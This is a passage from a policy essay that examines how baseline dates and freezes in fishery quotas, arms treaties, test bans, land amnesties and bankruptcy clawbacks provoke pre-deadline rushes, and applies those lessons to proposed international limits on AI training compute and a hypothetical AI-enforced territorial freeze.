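HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making a common refrigerant. Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* (2021) puts its warming effect at 14,600 times that of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying the gas. The number of credits depended on a baseline, the amount of gas the factory would supposedly have released otherwise. Destroying the gas was cheap and the credits were valuable, so a factory could profit by making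 more of it to destroy.

Some factories apparently did produce extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it. A 2015 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and another potent greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride. All of these projects raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits, and the timing makes coincidence unlikely.

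China later paid its own factories to destroy HFC-23. According to IGSD's *China HFC 23 policy brief* (2024), the subsidy fell from 4 yuan per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2014 to 1 yuan in 2019, and then ended. In 2015 the government also began requiring new refrigerant factories to build facilities for disposing of the gas, a requirement that, unlike a credit, gives factories no reason to make more of it.

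It is less clear whether producers inflated the baselines for other hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerants covered by the Kigali Amendment. Governments agreed this treaty in 2016 and set future base years. For China and most other developing countries, the limit is based on average HFC production and use in 2020–2022, plus 65% of an older baseline for the chemicals that HFCs replaced. An extra 30 tonnes in any one of those years would raise a country's limit by 10 tonnes.

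China got a generous limit. It had to cap its use at the baseline from 2024, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* explains. Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising* puts China's use in 2023 at 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total* reports that it could legally grow by up to 15%. But the 65% supplement could have created that spare room without any manipulation. It would be stronger evidence of manipulation if factories made more than their customers wanted in 2020–2022 and cut back afterwards. Measurements of HFCs in the air can't settle this, because much of the gas leaks from equipment years after a factory made it. Producers had a clear incentive to inflate the baseline, but these figures don't show that they did.

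### The case for and against grandfathering

The main argument for grandfathering is that it gets existing users to agree. Libecap, in *Assigning property rights in the common pool*, compares fisheries with the American frontier, where squatters settled land before the government had surveyed it. Congress gave them preference for legal title because ignoring them would have led to conflict with new claimants. Libecap also argues that existing users have often invested in equipment with no other use, and may be able to use the resource most cheaply.

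These are good reasons to give existing users some of the rights, but they don't justify giving them all of the rights permanently. A boat owner who borrowed money for a trawler needs enough fishing rights to repay the loan, but doesn't need to hold them forever. Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr (2002) found in *Fishing Quota Markets* that New Zealand's quota prices rose over the scheme's first fifteen years, even after accounting for other influences such as fish prices. Prices rose most for stocks whose catch limits had been cut the most. Owners who had received quota free could keep the gain. In Iceland, much of the public now questions the original division, mainly because boat owners got their quota free.

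The moral objection to grandfathering is that it rewards the people who did most to cause the problem. Beder, in *Equity participation precautionary principles applied*, points out that the largest quotas go to those who caught the most fish and fished least sustainably. That is unfair to a fisherman who held back to let the stock recover, and it discourages others from holding back next time. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) still treats grandfathering as a principle of justice, because undermining people's current livelihoods can also be unjust. That defence is stronger for a village that depends on fishing than for a company that doubled its fleet during the base period.

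*A price on warming with a supply chain directed market* (2020) adds that free permits lower a company's incentive to cut pollution. This is true when the baseline years are updated, but much less so when they are fixed, because a company that pollutes less can sell the permits it doesn't need. The paper's other objections, that free permits bring windfalls and favor existing companies over new ones, apply in both cases.

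### Auctions and equal shares

An auction removes the reason to build up a record of use, because past use earns no discount. It can also give rights directly to whoever values them most, and it raises money for the public. Chile has used auctions for four fisheries. Each share lasts ten years and shrinks by a tenth of its original size every year, and the government auctions the part it gets back. So newcomers can buy in each year, and existing owners have time to adjust.

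Auctions have been harder to keep elsewhere. Estonia auctioned 10% of its quota each year and gave out the rest by past catch, but stopped re-auctioning under industry pressure. Russia abandoned its auctions in 2004, after they had brought the state substantial income but left fishing companies with lower profits and more debt.

Lynham found that governments later revised the original division in 52% of the fisheries that used auctions and 41% of those that used catch history, but in none that used equal shares. This is weak evidence that equal shares are more stable, because only eleven fisheries used them and most of the boats in those fisheries already had similar catches, so few owners had much reason to object. Estonia and Russia also account for 19 of the 25 auction fisheries where governments revised the division.

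Equal shares remove the reason to catch more once a fisher has qualified, but they can leave a strong reason to qualify. In the wreckfish scheme, regulators divided half of the quota equally among permit holders who had landed more than 5,000 pounds in either 1989 or 1990. There were 49 shareholders in 1992, and the yearly limit was 2 million pounds. The equal half therefore let each of them catch about 20,000 pounds of fish a year, even those who had barely passed the threshold. A boat owner who expected this rule and was just short of the threshold would have had a strong reason to make another trip.

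Ash and Birch could use either method for their 40 free plots. If they split the plots equally, the treaty must name the two countries as recipients, because if it promised an equal share to every state in the region, Ash could split into two states and collect twice. If they hold an auction, Ash might be rich enough to buy all 40 plots, so Birch would probably insist on half the proceeds. An auction also works only if bidders who already occupy a plot get no advantage.

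Neither auctions nor equal shares suit land where people already live. Families would have to bid for their own homes or share them with strangers, and they would resist any AI that tried to make them. For inhabited land, the AI would have to rely on some form of grandfathering, with base years that ended before anyone expected the freeze. It could reserve auctions and equal shares for whatever nobody was using during those years.

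## Freezing arsenals and computing power at existing levels

Governments have used existing holdings as a baseline for weapons as well as fish. Several recent proposals would restrict AI by controlling compute, and arms treaties are their closest precedents. Under those treaties, governments often had difficulty deciding how to count things that were half built on the baseline date.

### The battleship *Mutsu*

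On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the great powers stop building battleships at once and scrap many of those they had. He wanted to base the limits on existing fleets, with partial credit for unfinished ships. The credit suited the United States, which had fifteen large warships under construction. He proposed a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, and argued that only finished ships should count.

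Hughes had listed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* for scrapping because he considered it unfinished. Japan had commissioned it on 24 October, nineteen days before the conference, and insisted it was complete. Schoolchildren had donated money to build it, so giving it up would have been unpopular. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship. In return, the United States finished two battleships it would otherwise have scrapped, and Britain built two new ones. The limits rose by 5%, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

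The United States gained equality with Britain without having to finish its building programme. Japan got a smaller share than it wanted, but the much richer United States could no longer outbuild it.

The conference caused little rush beforehand, because battleships take years to build and Hughes announced his figures without warning. Japan may have hurried the *Mutsu* into service, but it had launched the ship in May 1920, long before anyone called the conference. Navies rushed afterwards to build ships whose numbers the treaty didn't limit, and they built many cruisers just under the maximum size of 10,000 tons.

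### Nuclear powers and missile silos

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, but it recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other country that joins must promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The treaty gave the five nuclear powers a legal status that no other country could earn. Its cutoff date was already eighteen months in the past, so testing a bomb in 1968 would not have helped a sixth country qualify, and no other country tested one until India in 1974. The date probably explains only part of this delay, since few countries were close to having a bomb. It also removed only the legal reward for getting one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone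 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The date also did not limit how many weapons the five could hold, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

The interim agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972 limited the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. Neither side could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July, but each could finish the silos it had already begun. The United States had 1,054 launchers and none under construction. By American estimates, the Soviet Union had 1,618, including unfinished ones. For submarines, the baseline was the number of launchers in service or under construction on the day the agreement was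 signed, and each side could add some by retiring older launchers.

Counting unfinished silos helped the Soviet Union, just as counting unfinished ships had helped the United States in 1921. But the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and the agreement limited neither. Both sides then put more warheads on the launchers they were allowed to keep. The US Congress, unhappy with the unequal numbers, asked for equal limits in any later treaty.

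There is no good evidence that either side began extra silos in the five weeks between signature and the cutoff. The Soviet Union had been building silos quickly for years. Talks had been under way since 1969, though, so it may have built some of them to improve its position.

### Testing before a ban

Rushes before a freeze are easier to see in nuclear testing, because a test takes far less time than building a battleship. The table uses the Arms Control Association's counts for all countries.

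| Year | Tests | Main testers |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 | United States 32, Soviet Union 16 |
| 1958 | 116 | United States 77, Soviet Union 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | |
| 1960 | 3 | France 3 |
| 1961 | 71 | Soviet Union 59, United States 10 |
| 1962 | 178 | United States 96, Soviet Union 79 |
| 1963 | 50 | United States 47, France 3 |
| 1993 | 1 | China 1 |
| 1994 | 2 | China 2 |
| 1995 | 7 | France 5, China 2 |
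| 1996 | 3 | China 2, France 1 |

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, which is hard to explain except as a rush to test before the suspension began.

The peak in testing in 1962 is weaker evidence of a rush. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were difficult to detect (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Some of the 1962 tests may have been an attempt to finish before a ban. But the Soviet Union had ended the pause in testing in September 1961, and both sides had almost three years of postponed tests to catch up on. The Soviet Union also carried out no tests in 1963.

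Countries carried out far fewer tests before the 1996 treaty banning all tests, but their motive was plainer. In June 1995 President Chirac announced that France would carry out up to eight final tests and then sign, and it carried out six. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

A treaty can also cause a rush if it takes effect long after governments sign it. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. The United States carried out several larger tests in the three months before the limit applied.

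Bans on nuclear testing favour countries that have already tested a lot, because they keep what they learned, and knowledge can't be scrapped as surplus battleships can. France, for example, used its last test series partly to check the computer simulations that would replace testing.

### What the compute proposals would freeze

A trained AI model is like a test result in that its developer can keep using it after a ban on further training. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This limit was slightly below the frontier in mid-2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels.

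However, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Under the agreement, people could keep using these models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues reason that preventing their use isn't feasible because many are already public. The cutoff for this treatment is the day the agreement enters into force, so a company that saw the agreement coming would have a reason to finish its largest training run just beforehand, much as France finished its tests. An earlier cutoff could remove that reason for models on a company's own servers, but nobody could recall models already released.

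The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country may own. Owners would keep their chips in monitored facilities and could use them to run existing models. Factories could keep making chips under supervision. A country would therefore gain less from buying chips early than if its allowance depended on how many it had.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, recommends a different kind of deal, called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises its aim as slowing superintelligence down until the world is ready for it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal would work:

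1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. They establish where all existing chips are.
3. They move the chips into data centres that both countries can inspect.
4. Companies keep training models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate.

So Plan A's limit rises, and its baseline is equal treatment from now on rather than existing shares. Alexander thinks this "enforced tie" would appeal to China because it is behind. But the scenario gives the United States a large lead in compute in 2029, and equal ceilings wouldn't by themselves remove it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports one critic's view that China would accept equality but not a deal that locked in American superiority. Another critic expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. Japan and the United States had a similar dispute over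 whether Japan should be limited to 60% or 70% of American naval strength.

Plan A has no fixed procedure for settling such an argument. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that without one, governments would be reluctant to give a rival power over their economies. The project replied that it would welcome a better procedure, and that even its loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation.

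Letting compute grow means governments don't have to agree on each country's share, but it makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while software progress paused. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and in 2040 about 600 times faster. A freeze on chips would prevent this speedup.

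*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to proposing a freeze on an existing advantage. The first step it proposes is to preserve the leverage that the United States and its allies now have over the most advanced chips, with a registry of transfers. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this would favour whoever was ahead at the start, so countries outside the group would have the same complaint.

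The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the analogy with arms control, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons to count and cap, and that countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This is a good reason to doubt that a cap on chips would freeze the balance of power, but it doesn't show that governments can't count chips.

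### Undeclared chips

Both detailed plans expect governments to hide chips. Scher and colleagues would require countries to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to submit their registers. Inspectors would check the registers against sales records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblower reports.

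They expect to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, but finding those with 16 to 100 chips might take two years. By their calculations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the training limit in about 12 days, one of 100 in 117 days, and one of 16 in two years. They warn that registering clusters in stages, largest first, might give states more opportunities to hide chips. Even so, inspectors may have to work in that order because large data centres are the easiest to find.

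The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and Plan A assumes that the other 1.5% are in a secret military project. Replying in a discussion of the plan, the project considers a country that diverts chips "in advance of the deal" and estimates that such a country would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The project estimates a chance of around 10% that a secret effort of this kind would reach AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and a chance of about 50% that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade by then.

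If declared compute grew 100-fold, the hidden 1.5% would shrink to about 0.015% of the total. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share. A small share makes it hard to overtake a rival that is still advancing, but the same number of chips may still be enough to train something dangerous, especially as algorithms improve.

The draft agreement also discourages countries from accumulating chips under it and then leaving. To withdraw, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. That wouldn't recover chips it had hidden before joining.

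### Has anyone stockpiled compute?

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared that new American export controls would cut off their access. In October the United States restricted the A800, the main model they had ordered. All four companies also needed chips for the AI products they were building, so the $5 billion overstates how much they bought because of the expected controls.

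This was a rush to buy before a ban, like the extra fishing before Kiribati closed its waters, not an attempt to secure a larger allowance under a future treaty. There is no good public evidence that anyone has bought compute to secure such an allowance. Record spending on data centres isn't good evidence of it, because companies would buy chips anyway to train models and sell AI services. Better evidence would be a government buying chips it had no electricity to run, or orders jumping after treaty talks became public.

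The absence of such evidence isn't very reassuring, since no government has yet had a credible cap to prepare for. Neither detailed plan bases a country's main limit on the chips it owned beforehand, but parts of Plan A could still encourage a buildup. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also by Alexander, explains that smaller powers would receive a share of compute for joining. Governments might also introduce tradable permits for phone and laptop chips if production of those devices were heading for about twice its current level. If governments based either the shares or the permits on past ownership or output, countries and chip makers would have a reason to increase theirs first.

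A slow approval process would give them more time to do so. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, courts would hear their property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The court and Senate proceedings would be public, whereas Hughes could surprise a room of diplomats.

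If a treaty froze compute at existing levels, unfinished data centres would cause the same trouble as the *Mutsu*. Suppose Ash runs 100,000 chips, while Birch runs 60,000 and has a half-built data centre for another 40,000. The ratio is 5:3 if only working chips count, 5:4 if the half-built centre counts for half, and 1:1 if it counts in full. Each government would defend the method that favoured it. Counting orders would be even worse, because either side could place a huge order the week before the cutoff.

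## Past dates, hidden dates and clawbacks: preventing the rush

A treaty on compute could ignore any chips ordered in the final week. But buyers would hold back only if they believed governments would stick to the rule. Governments have tried several ways to make late grabs worthless, from mild warnings to taking things back afterwards.

### Warning dates in American fisheries

A *control date* is a published date after which new entry or use might not count towards future rights. American fisheries officials set one when they start considering a quota or permit scheme, because the scheme can take years to write and people could spend those years building a catch record. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024), people often rush to enter a fishery when officials are drafting a new plan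 for it.

The date is only a non-binding warning. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), officials told charter-boat operators that anyone who began taking anglers out for summer flounder, scup, black sea bass or bluefish after 11 February 2025 might have to stop. They had not decided to limit access, and they kept the right to pick another date or none. Ten months later, the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council was still reviewing draft options, according to its *December 2025 Council Meeting Summary* (2025).

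Officials can issue the warning early because it commits them to so little. For trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska, they chose 1 March 2013 and published the date in the Federal Register later that month. They expected most of the year's fishing to be over by then, so the notice would neither start a rush nor catch many people unprepared. Carroll (2016) reports that the council shelved the programme in December 2016, after the state of Alaska and the fishing industry failed to agree.

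Fishery regulators often set a control date without finishing a rule that uses it. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Dates for Greater Atlantic Region Fisheries* (January 2015) listed fifteen current dates. No action was under way for nine of them, and three more belonged to rules still in draft. Officials had finished deciding which permits qualified in only one case, a lobster fishery. The list may make the record look worse than it is, since it covers only current dates and could leave out older ones that had already served their purpose.

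Charter captains in the South Atlantic have had at least four warnings, and one who ignored the 1998 warning had lost nothing by March 2025. *Control Dates Established by the Gulf of Mexico, South Atlantic* (2011) lists control dates in 1998 and 2007, and the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Caribbean, Gulf of Mexico, and South Atlantic* (2024) adds 2016 and 2023. The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2018) dropped one plan that could have stopped new permits. The council paused the next plan in June 2024 and again in March 2025, according to its *Comprehensive Recreational For-Hire Limited Entry Amendment (Paused)*.

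Officials do sometimes keep to a control date. When the Pacific council limited permits for sardines, mackerel and similar fish, a boat qualified only if it had landed 100 tonnes between January 1993 and the control date, 5 November 1997. The hardest test was Pacific whiting, for which officials set a control date of 6 November 2003 but did not start the quota scheme until January 2011, according to a federal appeal court's judgment in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (Ikuta, 2016). They still ignored what boats had caught since 2003 and what processing plants had handled since 2004.

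Pacific Dawn, which had caught far more whiting in the years just before 2010, sued. A lower court told officials to reconsider because they had not explained why boats and plants had different end dates. The council considered extending the period to 2007 or 2010, heard more than seven hours of public testimony, and kept the original dates. Officials reasoned that if they kept abandoning control dates, each new one would become "a signal to harvesters to intensify their efforts". They also thought it unfair to reward people who had ignored the warning at the expense of those who had heeded it. The appeal court found this reasonable.

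Keeping the promise meant that some quota went to people who no longer fished. According to Courthouse News, Pacific Dawn complained that 34 permits had gone to companies that left the fishery in 2003. Some of this was bound to happen with seven years between the warning and the scheme. That supports keeping the gap short, but it is only a weak reason to move the date.

These cases give a fisherman a mixed record for judging whether to take a warning seriously, but they don't show how much speculative fishing the dates prevented.

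### Cutoffs that have already passed

A government can avoid the waiting period by making a rule apply from the day it is announced, or earlier. The United States left such a period in October 1986, when it passed a law raising the top tax rate on long-term capital gains (profits from selling shares and other assets) from 20% to 28%, starting in January. Americans hurried to sell first, and the gains they reported rose from about $172 billion in 1985 to $328 billion in 1986, then fell to $148 billion in 1987.

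Britain raised its main capital gains tax rates on 30 October 2024 and applied them to sales made that day, so nobody could sell at the old rates after hearing the chancellor's speech. But newspapers had predicted the rise for months, and many investors had already sold. A same-day cutoff prevents only the part of the rush that the announcement itself would cause.

The European Union's deforestation regulation bars companies from selling beef, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya or wood in the EU if the product comes from land deforested after 31 December 2020. The European Commission proposed the regulation in November 2021, more than ten months after that cutoff, so nobody could beat the deadline by clearing forest once the proposal was out.

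Even then the date was open to bargaining. The European Parliament wanted the end of 2019 and the member governments wanted the end of 2021, before they settled on the Commission's date. A farmer who cleared land in December 2021 would have qualified if the governments had won. The EU also postponed enforcement in 2024 and again in 2025. It left the cutoff alone both times, but a farmer who has seen two deadlines postponed may reasonably wonder whether the third will hold. Farmers who clear land after the cutoff can also sell to buyers outside Europe, so the regulation removes only part of the reward for clearing forest.

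### Taking payments back

*Clawback* means letting a transaction go ahead and reversing it later. American bankruptcy law uses it against a rush like the one before a freeze. When a company looks likely to fail, each creditor wants to be paid before the money runs out, and their demands can cause the failure.

Suppose a company has $100,000 left and owes two suppliers $100,000 each. It pays the first supplier $80,000 and files for bankruptcy a month later. The trustee, who gathers the company's assets for its creditors, can recover the $80,000, and each supplier then gets $50,000. The main conditions are that the payment was for an older debt, the company was insolvent at the time, and the creditor received more than it would have in a liquidation. The trustee can go back 90 days before the filing, or a year if the creditor was an insider such as a director or a relative, because insiders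 see trouble coming sooner.

The creditor need not have acted dishonestly. According to a 1977 congressional report, the rule is meant to discourage creditors from "racing to the courthouse to dismember the debtor". But if the trustee could recover every payment, suppliers would abandon any company that looked weak, so the law exempts ordinary payments on ordinary terms. ZZZZ Best, a carpet-cleaning company that turned out to be largely a fraud, borrowed $7 million from Union Bank and went bankrupt in July 1987. In its last 90 days it had paid the bank about $100,000 in interest. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that the exemption could cover interest on a long-term loan. Courts in territorial disputes make a similar exception for acts that merely continue what a state was already doing.

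Creditors can also plan around a fixed window. If the window is 90 days, a lender that gets extra collateral from a struggling company has a good reason to keep the company out of bankruptcy for 91.

The other weakness is that the creditor usually only has to give the money back. Suppose a taking is worth V, costs *k* to carry out, and has a chance *c* of reversal. The taker expects to gain

(1 − *c*) × V − *k*

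If V is 100 and *k* is 20, the taking is profitable unless the chance of reversal is above 80%. If the taker also had to pay a penalty equal to V on reversal, that threshold would fall to 40%. So a clawback rule for land should either include a penalty or catch nearly everyone. Land is also harder to return than money, because a tribunal can't bring back a felled forest or the people who died defending a village.

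### A standstill in Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. All three governments were putting up huts and plaques to strengthen their claims, much as you would expect given the critical date in territorial law.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 stopped this contest without deciding who was right. Under Article IV, nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can be "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying" a claim. Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A country that joins doesn't give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's, which is probably why all seven claimants could sign.

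Governments have still hedged a little. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, and in January 1978 her son became the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. Under Article IV the birth did not strengthen Argentina's claim, but the article covers only acts done while the treaty is in force, and a government might hope to argue that such a birth counts if the treaty ever collapsed.

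The treaty also created a new reason to build. Countries that joined later can vote at its meetings only while they carry out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a scientific station. Poland opened a station in 1977 and gained its vote the same year. A standstill can thus remove one reward for establishing a presence and accidentally add another, though a vote is a much less harmful reward than land.

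A standstill was easy to try in Antarctica. The continent has no permanent population, and the treaty opened all of it to scientists from any country, so it made little difference who claimed what. A standstill over farmland would leave the present holder with the harvest every year, so the other side would have good reason to want a decision on who owns the land. A standstill would suit the ten plots that Ash seized from Birch in 2010 only while a court heard the case.

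### Hiding the rule

People can't rush to meet a test if they don't know what it is. The legal scholar Jonathan Nash builds a general argument on this in *Allocation and Uncertainty* (2009). He recommends "retrospective allocation", which gives out rights according to what people did when they could not be sure it would count, and so had no special reason to overdo it. He compares this to a teacher who doesn't reveal which topics will be in the exam, so that students study all of them.

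Nash expects the first such scheme to catch everyone off guard, and perhaps the second and third too, but he expects sophisticated users to eventually anticipate the next one. They have time to prepare, since regulators often take years to turn a proposal into a rule. His answer is "constrained randomness". Users may know that past use will count, but not which years. One fishery could use the three years just before its scheme, and another a five-year period that ended three years earlier. The constraint is that officials choose only among tests that reward something worthwhile. Nash would not, for example, vary whether boat owners or crew members qualify.

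He concedes that people can hedge. A company that knows some of the next ten years will count can fish hard in all ten. He suggests that hedging costs more if officials use only three of the ten years instead of seven, because the company would have to overfish for a decade to influence three years of records. But for something divisible, like a catch, the gain over averaging seems small. An extra tonne has a 10% chance of counting in full if officials draw one year in ten by lot, while a tenth of it counts for certain if they average all ten. The expected reward is the same, and averaging doesn't leave anyone's livelihood to luck.

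For land, a hidden date in the future would make the rush worse. A state that seizes a valley usually still holds it the next year, whereas a boat has to catch its fish again every year. Suppose governments announce that they will secretly pick a day in the coming decade. A state that seizes a valley tomorrow will almost certainly hold it on that day, while a valley seized nine years from now has only a 10% chance of counting. Everyone would therefore have a reason to start at once. The hidden date for holdings should already be in the past when people first learn that it exists.

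Hidden criteria also produce arbitrary results. Nash points out that under Alaska's halibut and sablefish scheme, an owner who fished there from 1984 to 1987, spent three years in other waters and came back in 1991 would get nothing, while someone who fished there only in 1989 would get a share. Whoever chooses the date can also look up who would gain from it first, and Nash acknowledges that legislators could use an apparently neutral scheme to reward their favourites. A public lottery among past dates would prevent that, as long as officials fixed the list of dates before they saw the records.

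### Why surprise works poorly twice

The effect of a second surprise can be put in numbers. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that governments will announce a freeze and set the baseline at the day before. Anything taken earlier will count. If the land is worth V once protected, and the taker discounts the future at a rate *r*, land taken today is worth

V × [*h* / (1 + *r*) + *h*(1 − *h*) / (1 + *r*)² + …] = V × *h* / (*h* + *r*)

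Each term is the chance that the announcement comes in a particular year, discounted to today. The table assumes a 5% discount rate, free land worth 100, and two equal rivals competing for it as in the contest model.

| Chance of an announcement each year | Value of the prize today | Two rivals spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 8 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 |

Before anyone has tried a surprise freeze, most governments would probably put the chance of one near zero, so few would rush to grab anything. Once a freeze has happened or nearly happened, they would think another was much more likely and start grabbing before any announcement. Similarly, in Costello and Grainger's model of pollution and extraction rights, firms that expect a future scheme to reward past output may overproduce so much beforehand that society ends up worse off than with no regulation.

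Drawing the baseline date at random from the past would help deter these seizures. Suppose governments draw it from the ten years before the announcement. If Ash correctly predicts the announcement and seizes land two years ahead, the seizure has a 20% chance of counting, compared with 100% if the baseline is the day before the announcement. Land seized six months ahead has a 5% chance. The governments would need usable records for all ten years. They would also have to carry forward every honest sale made since the chosen date, or they would hurt ordinary buyers more than they deterred Ash.

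### Brazil's moving cutoffs

Much of the Brazilian Amazon is public forest that the government has never assigned to any use. People cut down the trees, put up fences, bring in cattle, and later ask for title to the land. Brazil has offered title to people who arrived before a cutoff date, and has repeatedly moved that date.

| Year | Measure | Latest occupation that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
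| 2009 | Law 11,952 | 1 December 2004 |
| 2017 | Law 13,465 | July 2008, or December 2011 on less generous terms |
| 2019 | Provisional Measure 910 | May 2014, or December 2018 on less generous terms |

The last of these was a presidential measure that took effect at once but needed Congress's approval within a few months. Congress let it lapse in May 2020. A Senate bill proposed another extension the following year.

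Together the cutoffs worked as a rolling baseline, although each one was already in the past when the government announced it and looks sensible on its own. Someone who occupied forest in 2006 and kept cattle there was too late under the first law but could qualify under the second eleven years later. The 2019 measure would have covered people who had arrived only a year before. Similarly, Brazil's 2012 Forest Code excused many landowners from restoring forest they had illegally cleared before 22 July 2008.

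A reasonable occupier would conclude that the next cutoff mattered more than the current one, and there are signs that people did. Azevedo-Ramos and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had entered about 11.6 million of the roughly 50 million hectares of unassigned public forest in a rural land registry as private land. Anyone can make an entry by declaring a boundary online. An entry gives no title, but it can support a later claim to have occupied the land for years. Researchers at Imazon, a Brazilian institute that studies the Amazon, have long argued that each extension of the cutoff encourages more invasions.

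This doesn't prove that the amnesties caused the clearing. Cattle are profitable even on stolen land, and the government weakened its environmental enforcement in 2019. Separating these causes would take a comparison like the one between the Phoenix Islands and neighbouring waters, which is hard to make because Brazil changed the rules over very large areas at once. Still, the amnesties clearly gave people an incentive to clear land. Governments kept relenting because each year the occupiers had more children in local schools, more debts to local banks, and more votes, which made evicting them harder for the politicians who had to decide on it.

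The governments that set a boundary-preserving AI's rules would need votes, even though the AI itself wouldn't, at least until the freeze began. During that same period, people would be deciding whether to take more land.

### The date of 5 October 1988

Brazilians have also argued for years about a fixed cutoff date. The constitution of 5 October 1988 recognises Indigenous peoples' rights to the lands they traditionally occupy. In a 2009 case about the Raposa Serra do Sol reserve, the Supreme Federal Court held that land qualified if Indigenous people were on it on the constitution's date. People who had already lost their land could qualify only if they were still resisting at the time, physically or in court. Farmers' organisations wanted to apply this test, known as the *marco temporal* or time limit, to every Indigenous claim.

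Their main argument is that a fixed date would give farmers certainty about their rights to the land. Many farmers hold titles that state governments issued decades ago, and some bought their land without knowing it was disputed.

The objection is that the date rewards expulsions completed by 1988. The exception for continued resistance doesn't help much, because Brazilian law treated many Indigenous people as wards of the state until 1988, which made it hard for them to sue for themselves. Under the test and the 2017 land law together, a rancher who occupied public forest in 2010 could get title, while a community that gunmen drove out in 1980 might have no claim to return.

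The Court rejected the test in September 2023, in a case about the land of the Xokleng people in southern Brazil. It also said some people who had bought such land in good faith should be compensated. Congress then put the test into law, overriding a presidential veto that December. The Court struck down that provision in December 2025, so under that ruling Indigenous people need not have been on the land in 1988 to claim it. The same month, the Senate approved a constitutional amendment to restore the test, but the amendment also needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies.

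A 1988 date prevents a rush no better than a 2008 date would have. The earlier date only changes who gets the land, as with the older baseline for Ash and Birch.

### Is it fair to change the rules afterwards?

The usual objection to retroactive rules is that people can follow only the law that exists when they act. Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, was following the law in December 1986 when he used a new tax break. He bought about $11.2 million of shares and sold them two days later to the company's employee share plan, losing about $630,000 on the sale but saving the estate $2.5 million in tax. A year later Congress closed the loophole retroactively. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1994, partly because Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little over a year.

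Carlton's trade had no purpose except to save tax, so it is hard to feel very sorry for the estate. The people harmed by Alaska's cutoff deserve more sympathy. The judges who upheld it called the case troubling because those harmed were "perfectly innocent people going about their legitimate business".

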